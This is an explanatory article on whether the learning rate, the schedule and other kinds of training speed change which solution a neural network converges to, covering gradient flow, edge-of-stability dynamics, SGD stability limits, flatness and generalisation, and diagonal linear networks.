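# Does the speed of training or scaling determine which solution a neural network learns?

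## What it means for training speed to select a solution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of training examples. A large network can usually fit its training examples in many ways, and two networks that fit them equally well may still differ in how they work internally and how they treat new inputs. For example, if every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, one network may learn to recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass, with the same loss on those photographs.

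Each of these outcomes is a solution, meaning a set of trained weights that fits the training data, together with the function those weights compute. Researchers call a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others its implicit bias. The starting weights, the algorithm and the order of the data all contribute to it. The speed of training may also contribute, or it may only change how soon training reaches the same solution. The answer is simple in an idealised case and much more complicated in practice.

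### Why there are many solutions

A toy model with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Its only training example has input (1, 1) and target 1. Every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits this example perfectly, so the solutions form a line. These solutions can give different outputs on other inputs. On (1, 0), the weights (½, ½) give ½ and the weights (¼, ¾) give ¼.

The same counting works for networks. Each example with a single numerical target imposes one equation on the weights, so fitting d examples leaves n − d directions in which the n weights can still move. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that for smooth networks with n > d, the set of zero-loss weights, if it is not empty, is a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. With ℓ outputs per example, the dimension is n − ℓd. A network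 with a million weights and 10,000 single-output examples would have a 990,000-dimensional surface of solutions.

A large surface of weights need not contain many different functions, because some movements along it leave the network's function unchanged. The count also does not carry over directly to the pretraining of language models, which uses more tokens (word fragments) than the models have weights. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual range at 7–20 tokens per weight for models that make the best use of training compute, and at up to 60,000 for small models meant to need little compute to run. Pretraining does not reach zero loss, so a "solution" there can only mean weights that reach some given low loss. Fine-tuning on a small data set brings back the situation Cooper describes.

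### How training moves the weights

Gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss L rises most steeply at the current weights θ, and moves the weights a little the other way:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ)

The factor η is the learning rate, or step size. It is rarely held constant. A typical schedule raises η from near zero over a short warmup, keeps it level for a while and then lowers it. Computing the gradient over all examples takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch at each step. The gradient of a batch equals the full gradient plus noise. Adam, a common algorithm for training language models, also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients take relatively larger steps.

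Many runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the decay, whose effect builds up over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained ("pretrained") model from its weights θ₀ on new, usually narrower data. This can damage the model's older abilities. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measures this forgetting by the loss on examples from the old tasks that are not used in fine-tuning.

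A network can fit its data in the lazy regime, where its initial features (the internal quantities it computes from an input) barely change, or in the rich regime, where training builds new ones. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) studies simple networks in which small starting weights lead to the rich regime and large ones to the lazy regime, at least when the training steps are very small.

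Research on this question uses "speed" in three senses: the learning rate and its schedule, the pace of fine-tuning (how abruptly new data push an existing model away from its old behaviour), and the pace at which developers enlarge the model or change the data during a run. Wall-clock time is not one of them, because the same run on faster chips takes the same steps and ends with the same weights, up to rounding.

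### Why a single global speed selects nothing

Imagine the steps becoming infinitely small and free of noise, so that the weights follow a smooth curve downhill. This limit is gradient flow. With a learning rate that varies over time it obeys

dθ/dt = −η(t)∇L(θ)

Now measure progress by the accumulated learning rate, τ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ η(s) ds, instead of by t. Since dτ/dt = η(t), the chain rule gives

dθ/dτ = (dθ/dt) / (dτ/dt) = −∇L(θ)

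The learning rate no longer appears in the equation. From a given start, the weights follow the same curve under every schedule, and the schedule only determines when they reach each point on it. Two runs with the same total τ end at the same weights, and if the curve has a limit, all runs in which τ grows without bound approach it. In the two-weight example above, gradient flow from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½) at any speed. The same holds with weight decay if the decay term is also multiplied by the learning rate, because λθ is then added to ∇L(θ) in the equation.

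A case with an exact formula shows the cancellation at work. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) solves gradient flow for a linear model with random inputs of variance σ² whose weights start at distance d from the target weights. Under a schedule μ(t) the loss is

L(t) = (σ²d²/2) · exp(−2σ² ∫₀ᵗ μ(s) ds)

so the shape of the schedule drops out and only its integral remains. The result also holds when the rate depends on the course of training itself. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that dividing the whole gradient by any positive, suitably well-behaved "clock" a(t) leaves the path of gradient flow unchanged, and the weights travel the whole of it provided that the accumulated time ∫dt/a(t) grows without bound. Conclusions about the path or its end point therefore carry over from one schedule to another. Conclusions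 about how long training takes do not.

Real training takes finite steps, so experiments have to show how far the argument holds. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained the same small image classifier at several learning rates η, using all training examples at every step. They plotted its sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights) against iterations × η, so that 100 iterations at η = 0.01 and 50 iterations at η = 0.02 both count as time 1. The curves coincided until each run's sharpness reached 2/η. Many of their other networks, including three standard image classifiers, also followed gradient flow closely up to that point, but a deep linear network and a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, did not.

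Experiments on language models give some indirect support. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates, always stopping at the same Spanish loss. At low rates, the product of learning rate and number of steps was constant, as the argument predicts, and lowering the rate further did not help the models retain English. At higher rates, the models forgot more. Equal products do not prove that the models followed the same path, but the pattern is what one would expect if speed matters only above some learning rate.

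### Where the argument fails

The derivation assumes infinitely small steps, no noise, the same speed for all weights, and a loss function that doesn't change during training. Speed can affect the outcome only if one of these assumptions fails or training stops before it converges.

Finite step size is the most familiar reason the rescaling argument fails. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, so it leaves the gradient-flow curve earlier when the learning rate η is larger. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) analyzes a model simple enough for proofs, in which gradient descent with a large step ends at a solution with sharpness of at most 2/η, while gradient flow goes to a sharper one. Hardly anyone would use steps small enough to avoid this, because training would take too long. For one of their image classifiers,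 Cohen and colleagues calculated that training would need at least 16,622 iterations at any step size that stayed below the threshold throughout, compared with 329 at η = 0.16. Practical training of such networks therefore mostly happens where the rescaling argument doesn't hold.

Gradient noise invalidates the argument for a different reason, which is that noise and steady progress accumulate at different rates. Each Adam update changes a weight by about the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. Over t steps, the weight moves a distance proportional to ηt if the updates all point the same way, but only η√t if their directions are random. Covering a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η with steady updates and 1/η² with noise.

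In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed both laws in one experiment. They pretrained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar with six interchangeable rules for expanding each symbol, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, and the curves for three learning rates coincided when plotted against ηt, so changing the learning rate only rescaled time. The models' internal representations of the deleted rules lasted far longer, and their curves coincided only when plotted against η²t. To check that noise was the cause, the researchers altered the loss so that the average push against a deleted rule vanished once the model had suppressed it. The representations decayed on the same curve as before.

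A run that reaches accumulated time τ = ηt has taken τ/η steps, so the two laws together imply that noise has moved its weights a distance proportional to η√(τ/η) = √(ητ). At the same τ, a run with ten times the learning rate has about three times the random displacement, even though its visible behaviour has changed by the same amount.

A learning-rate schedule can also affect the final loss through noise, even when the total accumulated time T is fixed. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) expresses the noise part of the final loss as ∫K(T − τ)φ(τ) dτ, where φ(τ) is the learning rate at accumulated time τ and K weights the noise by how long before the end it enters. Two schedules with the same T can give different values of this integral, but a difference in loss does not by itself show that the networks learned different solutions.

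Giving weights different speeds can change which solution gradient flow reaches. Suppose weight i has its own speed multiplier cᵢ, so that dθᵢ/dt = −η(t)cᵢ ∂L/∂θᵢ. Rescaling time removes η(t) but not the cᵢ. In the two-weight example, if θ₂ moves three times as fast as θ₁, gradient flow from (0, 0) ends at (¼, ¾) instead of (½, ½). Both solutions fit the training example exactly, and changing the overall learning rate can't turn one into the other.

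Singh tested this on real data by filling in missing entries of hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel, with a product of two smaller matrices. Two gradient-descent runs at different learning rates, stopped at the same training loss, produced nearly the same matrix. Adam's matrix was hundreds to thousands of times further from gradient descent's than those two were from each other, and the gap remained when Singh cut Adam's learning rate to 10⁻⁷. A modified Adam that divides all steps by one shared number came at least 293 times closer to gradient descent than ordinary Adam did. The relative rates thus mattered far more than the overall rate, which fits the argument well. However, these results compare fitted matrices in a simple model, and which matrix predicted the missing entries better varied from scene to scene once Singh tuned each method's learning rate.

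Early stopping is the easiest exception to explain. Two runs with different learning rates but the same number of steps stop at different points on the same curve, so the slower one may not yet have learned something that the faster one has. It would reach the same solution with more training.

Speed matters more when developers change the data or the model during the run. If they swap the data after 1,000 steps, a run at η = 0.01 has reached τ = 10 and a run at η = 0.1 has reached τ = 100, so the two networks are already different when training on the new data begins. Speed would cancel out again only if the swap were timed by τ. How much this difference affects the finished model depends on how sensitive that model is to the details of its training. This sensitivity is called path dependence, and researchers dispute its extent. Later sections examine whether speed leads to a different solution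 in each of these exceptions or only to a different stage of the same one.

### How to compare two solutions

The most direct way to compare two networks is by their behaviour on inputs outside the training set, but they may agree on every test researchers run and still differ on one nobody tried. For a long stretch of fine-tuning, for example, the outputs of Luo and colleagues' transformers would by themselves have suggested that the deleted rules were gone.

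Researchers therefore also compare representations, the internal values that a network computes for a given input. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a widespread measure. One feeds the same m inputs to both networks and records the values in a chosen layer as matrices X and Y, with one row per input and with the mean of each column subtracted. The products K = XXᵀ and M = YYᵀ then hold the similarity of every pair of inputs as each network represents them. In the notation of *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024), lightly adapted,

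CKA = HSIC(K, M) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(M, M)), with HSIC(K, M) = Tr(KCMC)/(m − 1)²

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, C is a matrix that subtracts means and HSIC stands for the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion. The result runs from 0 to 1 and amounts to the cosine of the angle between the two tables of similarities. Rotating the features or scaling them all by the same factor leaves it unchanged, which makes CKA suitable for networks that started from different random weights. With few inputs the usual estimate comes out too high, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a corrected version whose value is near zero when the agreement is no better than chance.

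Principal angles suit a model and its fine-tuned descendant. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tried CKA on fine-tuning runs, found it too noisy, and turned to the mean principal angle. They take the k directions along which a layer's values vary most, in the base model and in the fine-tuned one, and stack them as rows of matrices Q₁ and Q₂. Then

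mean principal angle = (1/k) Σᵢ arccos σᵢ(Q₁Q₂ᵀ)

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value, here the cosine of the i-th angle between the two sets of directions. Identical models score 0, and the angle grows as the representations turn away from the original. Unlike CKA this measure responds to a mere rotation of the features, so it means little for two networks without a common ancestor.

A third way to compare two trained networks is to measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. If there is no barrier, the networks probably lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. A barrier is harder to interpret, because it can also appear between networks that compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves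 a network's function unchanged, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped versions may produce a network that works badly.

Singh ran a midpoint version of this test. He trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated weights, then averaged each pair's weights and measured the rise in loss on held-out text. For pairs trained with Adam, the loss rose by 0.052 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), even after he had rotated one network to match the other as closely as possible. The rise was essentially zero both for algorithms whose steps do not depend on the rotation and for copies that had shared a short first stretch of training.

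### Why runs must be compared at the same loss

None of these measures can separate a different solution from an unfinished one unless the runs are at the same stage. Consider another invented model, with weights a and b that both start at 0 and the loss

L = ½(1 − a)² + (1/20)(1 − b)²

The problem has exactly one solution, a = b = 1, so training speed cannot select a different one. The weight b learns ten times more slowly than a. Gradient descent gives the following values.

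| Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.394 | 0.0184 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.995 | 0.395 | 0.0183 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 50 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.000002 |

When the two runs are compared at the same loss, the models are nearly identical. They differ only in the third decimal place, because the training steps have finite size. Comparing the runs after 500 steps instead would wrongly suggest that slow training produces a model that relies on a and neglects b, while fast training produces one that uses both.

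It makes sense to compare runs at the same loss because, under gradient flow, dL/dτ = −‖∇L(θ)‖², so the loss falls steadily along the curve and each loss value corresponds to one point. Two runs from the same start with the same loss must then have the same weights. If their weights differ, one of the exceptions applies.

Comparing methods at only one learning rate each can also mislead. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces that finding when each method runs only at the rate at which it learns best. But full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less, and across a range of rates, there is always a full fine-tuning checkpoint that learns more and forgets less than LoRA.

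Comparing networks at equal loss is also an imperfect way to control for progress. A high learning rate makes a run jitter around the floor of a valley in the loss, which raises its measured loss, so it may be further along than a quieter run with the same loss. And once two networks fit their data almost perfectly, it is hard to tell from their losses how long each has kept drifting. A comparison at a single loss is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison along a whole curve. Rofin and colleagues plotted general ability and mean principal angle against training loss throughout fine-tuning for four language models of about a billion weights each. At any given training loss, higher learning rates went with lower general ability and larger angles, which is hard to explain by differences in progress alone.

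## How step size rules out some minima

A minimum of the loss can hold the weights only if gradient descent, started slightly to one side of it, moves back towards it. Whether it does depends on the step size. Close to a minimum with curvature λ, the loss for a single weight is roughly L(x) = ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum. The gradient is λx, so one step gives

x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

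The distance to the minimum shrinks if the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means ηλ < 2. If ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

Suppose a loss has one minimum with curvature 15 and another with curvature 40.

| Learning rate η | Limit 2/η | Factor at curvature 15 | Factor at curvature 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | −0.5 | −3 |
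| 0.04 | 50 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

At η = 0.1, a run can't settle at the sharper minimum however long it trains. If it started 0.001 away, it would be 59 away after ten steps if the loss kept its parabolic shape. At η = 0.04, a run can settle at either minimum, depending on where it starts. In this example, training speed therefore affects which solution the network can learn.

With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. Near a minimum, the distance from it along each eigenvector of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) evolves independently, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, must be below 2/η. The usual form of momentum, which carries a fraction β of each step over into the next, raises this limit to (2 + 2β)/η. The condition rules out some minima but doesn't determine which of the others a run reaches.

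### Minibatches make the limit stricter

In training on small batches, the curvature itself varies from step to step. Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, analyse stochastic gradient descent (SGD) around minima that fit every training example perfectly. Let a be the average curvature over the examples, s its standard deviation and B the batch size. One step multiplies x by a random factor with mean 1 − ηa and, if the batch is a small part of the data, variance of about η²s²/B. The average of x² therefore changes at each step by the factor

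(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B

It stays bounded if this is at most 1, which rearranges to

η(a² + s²/B) ≤ 2a

With a = 10 and no noise, the limit on η is 0.2. With s = 20 and B = 4, the noise term s²/B is 100, the same as a², and the limit falls to 0.1. At η = 0.15, the average distance would still halve at every step, but the average squared distance would grow by a factor of 2.5.

Noise can thus determine which of two equally sharp minima SGD ends at. Wu, Ma and E built a loss from two examples, with two minima of curvature 2. Both examples have curvature 2 at one minimum, but they have 0.2 and 3.8 at the other (the paper's text mistakenly halves these numbers). Full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.7 stayed at whichever minimum it started near. SGD with one example per step always left the minimum where the examples' curvatures differ and ended at the other.

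They also tested the condition on trained networks. The largest spread it permits for any value of a is √B/η. Full-batch training at η = 0.1 brought a clothing-image classifier to a minimum with a spread of 45.2. This exceeds the limits of 10 for B = 1 and 20 for B = 4, and SGD left the minimum with either batch size. After training on data with 200 randomly labelled images added, the spread was 51.7. SGD with B = 100, for which the limit is 100, stayed at the minimum, as predicted.

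Later work bounds the total curvature over all directions. Wu, Zhang and Su (2022) prove for squared-error loss that, at a minimum that is stable under SGD, the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures is at most of order √B/η. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) bounds the sum of the curvatures themselves, Tr(H) ≤ 2/η. At η = 0.1, a minimum with curvature 1 in each of 100 directions would pass the full-batch test, since its sharpness is 1 and the limit is 20, but it would fail this one because its curvatures sum to 100 and the limit is again 20.

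The extra restriction weakens quickly as batch size grows. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that reducing the batch size can lower the stability limit but never raise it, and suggests that at moderate batch sizes the limit is already very close to its full-batch value. In the example above, the limit on η is back up to 0.188 at B = 64.

Averages of squares can also make a minimum look less stable than it is for most runs. For example, if SGD trains on one of two examples at a time, with curvatures 5 and 25 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance x from the minimum by 0.5 or −1.5. The average of x² then grows by a factor of 1.25 per step. But a typical run uses both examples about equally often, and one step on each shrinks x to 0.75 of its size. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore defines stability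 by whether SGD has a positive probability of converging near the minimum, which is a weaker condition and excludes fewer minima.

### Why training ends up at the limit

Stability only requires a sharpness below 2/η, but full-batch training tends to end with a sharpness almost exactly at that limit. Wu, Ma and E trained two image classifiers at several learning rates until the loss was below 10⁻⁴, then measured the sharpness of the solutions.

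| Learning rate η | Limit 2/η | Clothing images | Aeroplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

All of these runs had almost completely fitted their data, so unfinished training probably doesn't explain the differences. The clothing classifier at η = 0.01 is the exception, because its sharpness stopped far below the limit. Training from those starting weights presumably doesn't lead anywhere sharper, in which case a lower learning rate would change little.

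Cohen and colleagues later found why so many runs reach this limit. As long as the sharpness is below 2/η, training tends to raise it, which they call progressive sharpening. In one standard image classifier trained with a close approximation to gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The effect is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness typically drops at the end of training. Progressive sharpening still has no accepted theoretical explanation.

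When the sharpness crosses 2/η, the weights start to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as they would on a parabola, and eventually the loss spikes. The run doesn't then diverge, though it would on a parabola. Instead it enters a regime called the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers at or just above 2/η and the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run.

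The cap on sharpness rises when the learning rate falls. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at η = 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped only at the new limit of 300. A high peak rate followed by decay therefore doesn't guarantee a flat final solution. It does keep the weights out of sharp regions for part of the run, which may affect where they are when the limit rises.

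### How an unstable run recovers

A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, so it can't explain the recovery. A loss whose curvature changes can. Take L(x, y) = ½yx², where every point with x = 0 and y > 0 is a minimum with sharpness y. Gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηy)x

y ← y − ½ηx²

With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. A run starts just above it, at x = 0.1 and y = 21. At first, each step multiplies x by about −1.1, and y barely moves because x² is tiny. By step 35, |x| has reached about 1.5, and y, now falling by about 0.1 per step, drops below 20. The oscillation then dies out, and the run settles at a minimum with a sharpness of about 18.9.

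Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that real networks have the same mechanism, which they named self-stabilisation. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, set out the argument as follows. Let the weights oscillate around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction u, with displacement x, and let S be the sharpness. The gradient at the actual weights is approximately

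∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

Without oscillation, the gradient ∇L(w̄) alone would drive training. The term xSu changes sign with x and keeps the oscillation going. The term ½x²∇S has the same sign whether x is positive or negative, so it pushes the weights toward lower sharpness at every step, and more strongly when the oscillation is larger. In the simplest case, this produces a cycle. Progressive sharpening raises the sharpness S above 2/η, and the oscillation grows until it pushes S back below that limit. The oscillation then dies down, and S starts to rise again.

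The catapult effect, which Lewkowycz and colleagues described in 2020, occurs when the sharpness is above 2/η at the start of training. The run immediately becomes unstable, but instead of diverging it sometimes reaches a region flat enough for its step size. The two-variable example is a catapult. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training at the edge of stability may be an endless series of small catapults.

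A full explanation of the table above would also show why the final sharpness is so close to the limit, since many simple models leave a larger gap. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a function and proves that, for a large local region of starting points, the final sharpness on it is close to the limit.

### The path without the oscillations

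The oscillations are chaotic in detail, but Cohen, Damian and colleagues argue that only their average size matters for where training goes. They average the gradient formula over many steps. The term xSu drops out because x averages zero, and x² becomes its average, σ². This gives a smooth curve that they call the central flow:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The only unknown is σ². Since the sharpness neither rises nor falls at the edge of stability, they choose the value that makes dS/dt = 0:

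σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. Inserting this value removes from the loss gradient exactly the part that would raise the sharpness. The weights therefore slide along the boundary of the region where S ≤ 2/η. Inside that region σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow, which also takes over again if it would lower the sharpness by itself.

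In this account, the learning rate η only sets the speed when it acts as the factor in front of the bracket, as in gradient flow. But it also sets the boundary 2/η, and rescaling time does not change that boundary.

The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it is mostly numerical. For a small image transformer, the distance between the actual weights and the central flow stayed small throughout, while the distance to gradient flow kept growing. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations, and it worked on five other architectures. It becomes less accurate at very large learning rates and tends to do worse with cross-entropy. The experiments used small networks because computing the flow takes a lot of compute, and full batches because the theory doesn't yet cover minibatch noise.

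### Adam and single-pass training

Adam has no fixed ceiling on sharpness, because the step size it applies to each weight changes during training. Cohen, Damian and colleagues analyse RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Like Adam, it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of gradient size. RMSProp becomes unstable when its effective sharpness exceeds 2. Effective sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after each row has been multiplied by the corresponding weight's step size.

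Oscillations reduce the effective sharpness in two ways. They push the weights towards lower curvature, as in gradient descent, and they make the gradients larger, which raises ν and shortens the steps. A minimum too sharp for the initial step size may therefore become stable once the steps have shrunk.

The effect of η is easiest to see in a simplified version with one ν for all weights. At the edge of stability, the actual step size averages 2/S, whatever η is. A higher η only strengthens the pull towards flatter regions, so it still influences the path but doesn't set a hard limit on sharpness. When the researchers removed this pull from their equations for RMSProp, the weights moved into sharper regions, where the steps became smaller and the loss fell more slowly.

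In single-pass training, where almost every batch is new, the loss usually doesn't reach zero. Individual examples therefore still have gradients at a minimum of the average loss, and the resulting noise keeps the weights moving. The condition of Wu, Ma and E assumes a perfect fit, so it doesn't apply as it stands. The limit 2/η still holds in a weaker form. With fresh batches, the average displacement from a minimum still changes by the factor 1 − ηλ at each step, so a minimum with λ above 2/η remains unstable.

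We know less about how close real training runs come to that limit. According to Cohen and colleagues, the sharpness doesn't always settle in ordinary minibatch training, and no one can calculate its value from the learning rate and batch size. Still, larger steps and smaller batches lead to flatter regions. In language models, the sharpness also depends on how the learning rate decays.

### When the limit constrains the function

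A step size that rules out some settings of the weights may not rule out any function. Consider a network with two weights that outputs abx, trained on the example x = 1 with target 1 and loss ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 fits the example and computes the same function. The sharpness at such a pair is a² + b², which is 2 for (1, 1) and about 25 for (5, 0.2). At η = 0.1 gradient descent can't stay at (5, 0.2), but it can still learn the same function by settling at a pair such as (1, 1).

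The same trick works in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Multiplying the weights and biases that feed a hidden unit by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes the sharpness without changing the function. So a step size rules out a function only if every set of weights that computes it is too sharp.

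Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, apply this idea to a simple kind of diffusion model. Diffusion models generate data by removing noise in many small steps. The network is trained on noisy copies of the examples to learn the score, which indicates the direction from a noisy point back towards likely data. The function that exactly minimises the training loss has memorised the examples, so generating with it reproduces them. In practice, diffusion models memorise only moderately, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the learning rate is one reason.

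The theorem covers one-dimensional data and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A stable minimum has limited sharpness, and the proof converts this limit into a limit on the function. When the loss is close to its lowest possible value, the total change in the function's slope, weighted towards the middle of the data, can be at most about 1/(2η). The memorising score has to bend sharply between neighbouring training points. Any network that comes close enough to it has a total slope change of at least μn²Δ/(2¹¹σ²), where σ is now the noise level, n the number of examples, Δ the smallest gap between them and μ the factor by which the model shrinks the data before adding noise. For small enough σ the two requirements conflict if

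η > 2¹²σ²/(μn²Δ)

and then no stable minimum can come arbitrarily close to the memorising score.

The guaranteed gap is tiny, though. The bound on the extra loss contains the factor 1/(2³⁶A⁴σ⁴), where A is the largest allowed output weight. With the paper's safe choice of A, which is proportional to 1/σ⁶, the gap shrinks like σ²⁰. The theorem proves that the effect exists, but only the experiments can show whether it is large enough to matter.

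In those experiments, the researchers trained proportionally longer at lower learning rates, so slow runs had as much total training time (learning rate times number of steps) as fast ones. With 20 one-dimensional training points, lower rates brought the learned function closer to the memorising score. They then trained a small diffusion model on ten points in the plane. At η = 0.05 it generated points close to the training data, and at η = 2 its output resembled the distribution the data came from. However, that distribution was Gaussian, and a model generates a Gaussian when its score is linear, the simplest function available to it. The large step size may have looked better here because the simplest answer happened to be right. The fast runs also ended with a higher training loss, so the large step size kept the model from reaching the best fit rather than selecting among equally good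 fits.

### Whether flatter solutions generalise better

Many researchers have assumed that large steps improve a network's performance on new data because flat minima generalise better, and there is some support for this. For the simple models it studies, *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* proves that minima stable under gradient descent or SGD generalise well. In Wu, Ma and E's escape experiment with the clothing images, test accuracy was 80.04% at the original minimum and between 80.26% and 80.73% after the runs had left it for flatter ones, a gain of less than one percentage point.

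The example of abx shows that raw sharpness can't be the whole explanation, since rescaling a and b can change it without changing the function. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested measures unaffected by such rescaling in 2023 on image and language models, most of them transformers, and found that they also predicted generalisation poorly. The measures correlated mainly with training settings such as the learning rate, and those settings helped generalisation in some cases and hurt it in others. In several cases the sharper models did better on data that differed from the training set.

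This suggests that learning rate may be a common cause of flatness and good generalisation. Raising it lowers sharpness and also changes the solution in other ways, some of which affect generalisation, so flat solutions can generalise well without flatness being the reason. Cohen, Damian and colleagues note that even where good generalisation needs a large learning rate, the best results usually need small batches too, which the full-batch limit on sharpness doesn't explain.

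More recent work doesn't support the simple version either. Wu, Marion and colleagues say explicitly that their result doesn't guarantee better samples at higher learning rates. Sanyal and colleagues (2026) study regression problems in which only a few inputs matter. They use diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough that researchers can calculate which solution training selects. In these problems, the flatter solution can be the one that wrongly spreads its weight over many inputs, and a large learning rate can favour either solution.

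## A model where the selection can be calculated

Suppose a regression model predicts β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d from d inputs and has fewer than d training examples, so that many sets of coefficients β fit them exactly. If gradient descent trains the coefficients directly, any step size at which it converges leads to the same β, as Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, point out. A diagonal linear network writes each coefficient as a product of two weights instead:

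βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, or β = u ⊙ v for short

This is the network abx with a separate pair of weights for each input. It can compute the same functions as the plain regression, but the step size affects which of them it learns. The usual test is again a problem in which only a few inputs matter, so a sparse solution, with most coefficients at zero, predicts new data better than a dense one.

### How the initial scale selects a solution

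Let every uᵢ start at √2·α and every vᵢ at 0, so that β starts at 0, and let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ. Under gradient flow

duᵢ/dt = −gᵢvᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −gᵢuᵢ

Both uᵢ² and vᵢ² change at the rate −2gᵢuᵢvᵢ, so the balance uᵢ² − vᵢ² keeps its initial value of 2α² throughout training. It follows that

dβᵢ/dt = −(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)gᵢ = −2√(βᵢ² + α⁴) · gᵢ

If α is large, the square root is about α² for every coefficient, so they all learn at the same speed, as in plain regression. Training then ends at the fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. If α is small, a coefficient's speed is roughly proportional to its current size, so coefficients grow exponentially. One with a slightly larger gradient soon becomes much larger than the others and fits the data before they have grown much.

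Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the whole transition. Among all β that fit the data, gradient flow reaches the one with the lowest hyperbolic entropy, which for a = α² is

ψₐ(β) = ½ Σᵢ [βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/a) − √(βᵢ² + a²) + a]

Arcsinh is nearly linear for small arguments and logarithmic for large ones. ψₐ is therefore roughly proportional to the sum of squares Σβᵢ² when a is large, and to the sum of absolute values Σ|βᵢ| when a is small. The sum of absolute values is called the ℓ1 norm, and it favours sparse solutions.

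A single training example with input (1, 2) and target 2 shows the effect. A fit needs β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, and gradient flow arrives at these coefficients:

| Initial scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.810 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.965 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.996 |

The sparse solution is harder to reach than the dense one. Woodworth and colleagues prove that a moderately large α brings the solution very close to the smallest sum of squares, but their guarantee for the smallest ℓ1 norm requires an exponentially small α. If the input in the example is (1, 1.1) and the target is 1, the two coefficients grow at similar speeds. At α = 0.1 they end at 0.37 and 0.57, and even at α = 10⁻¹⁰ the first is still 0.013 instead of 0.

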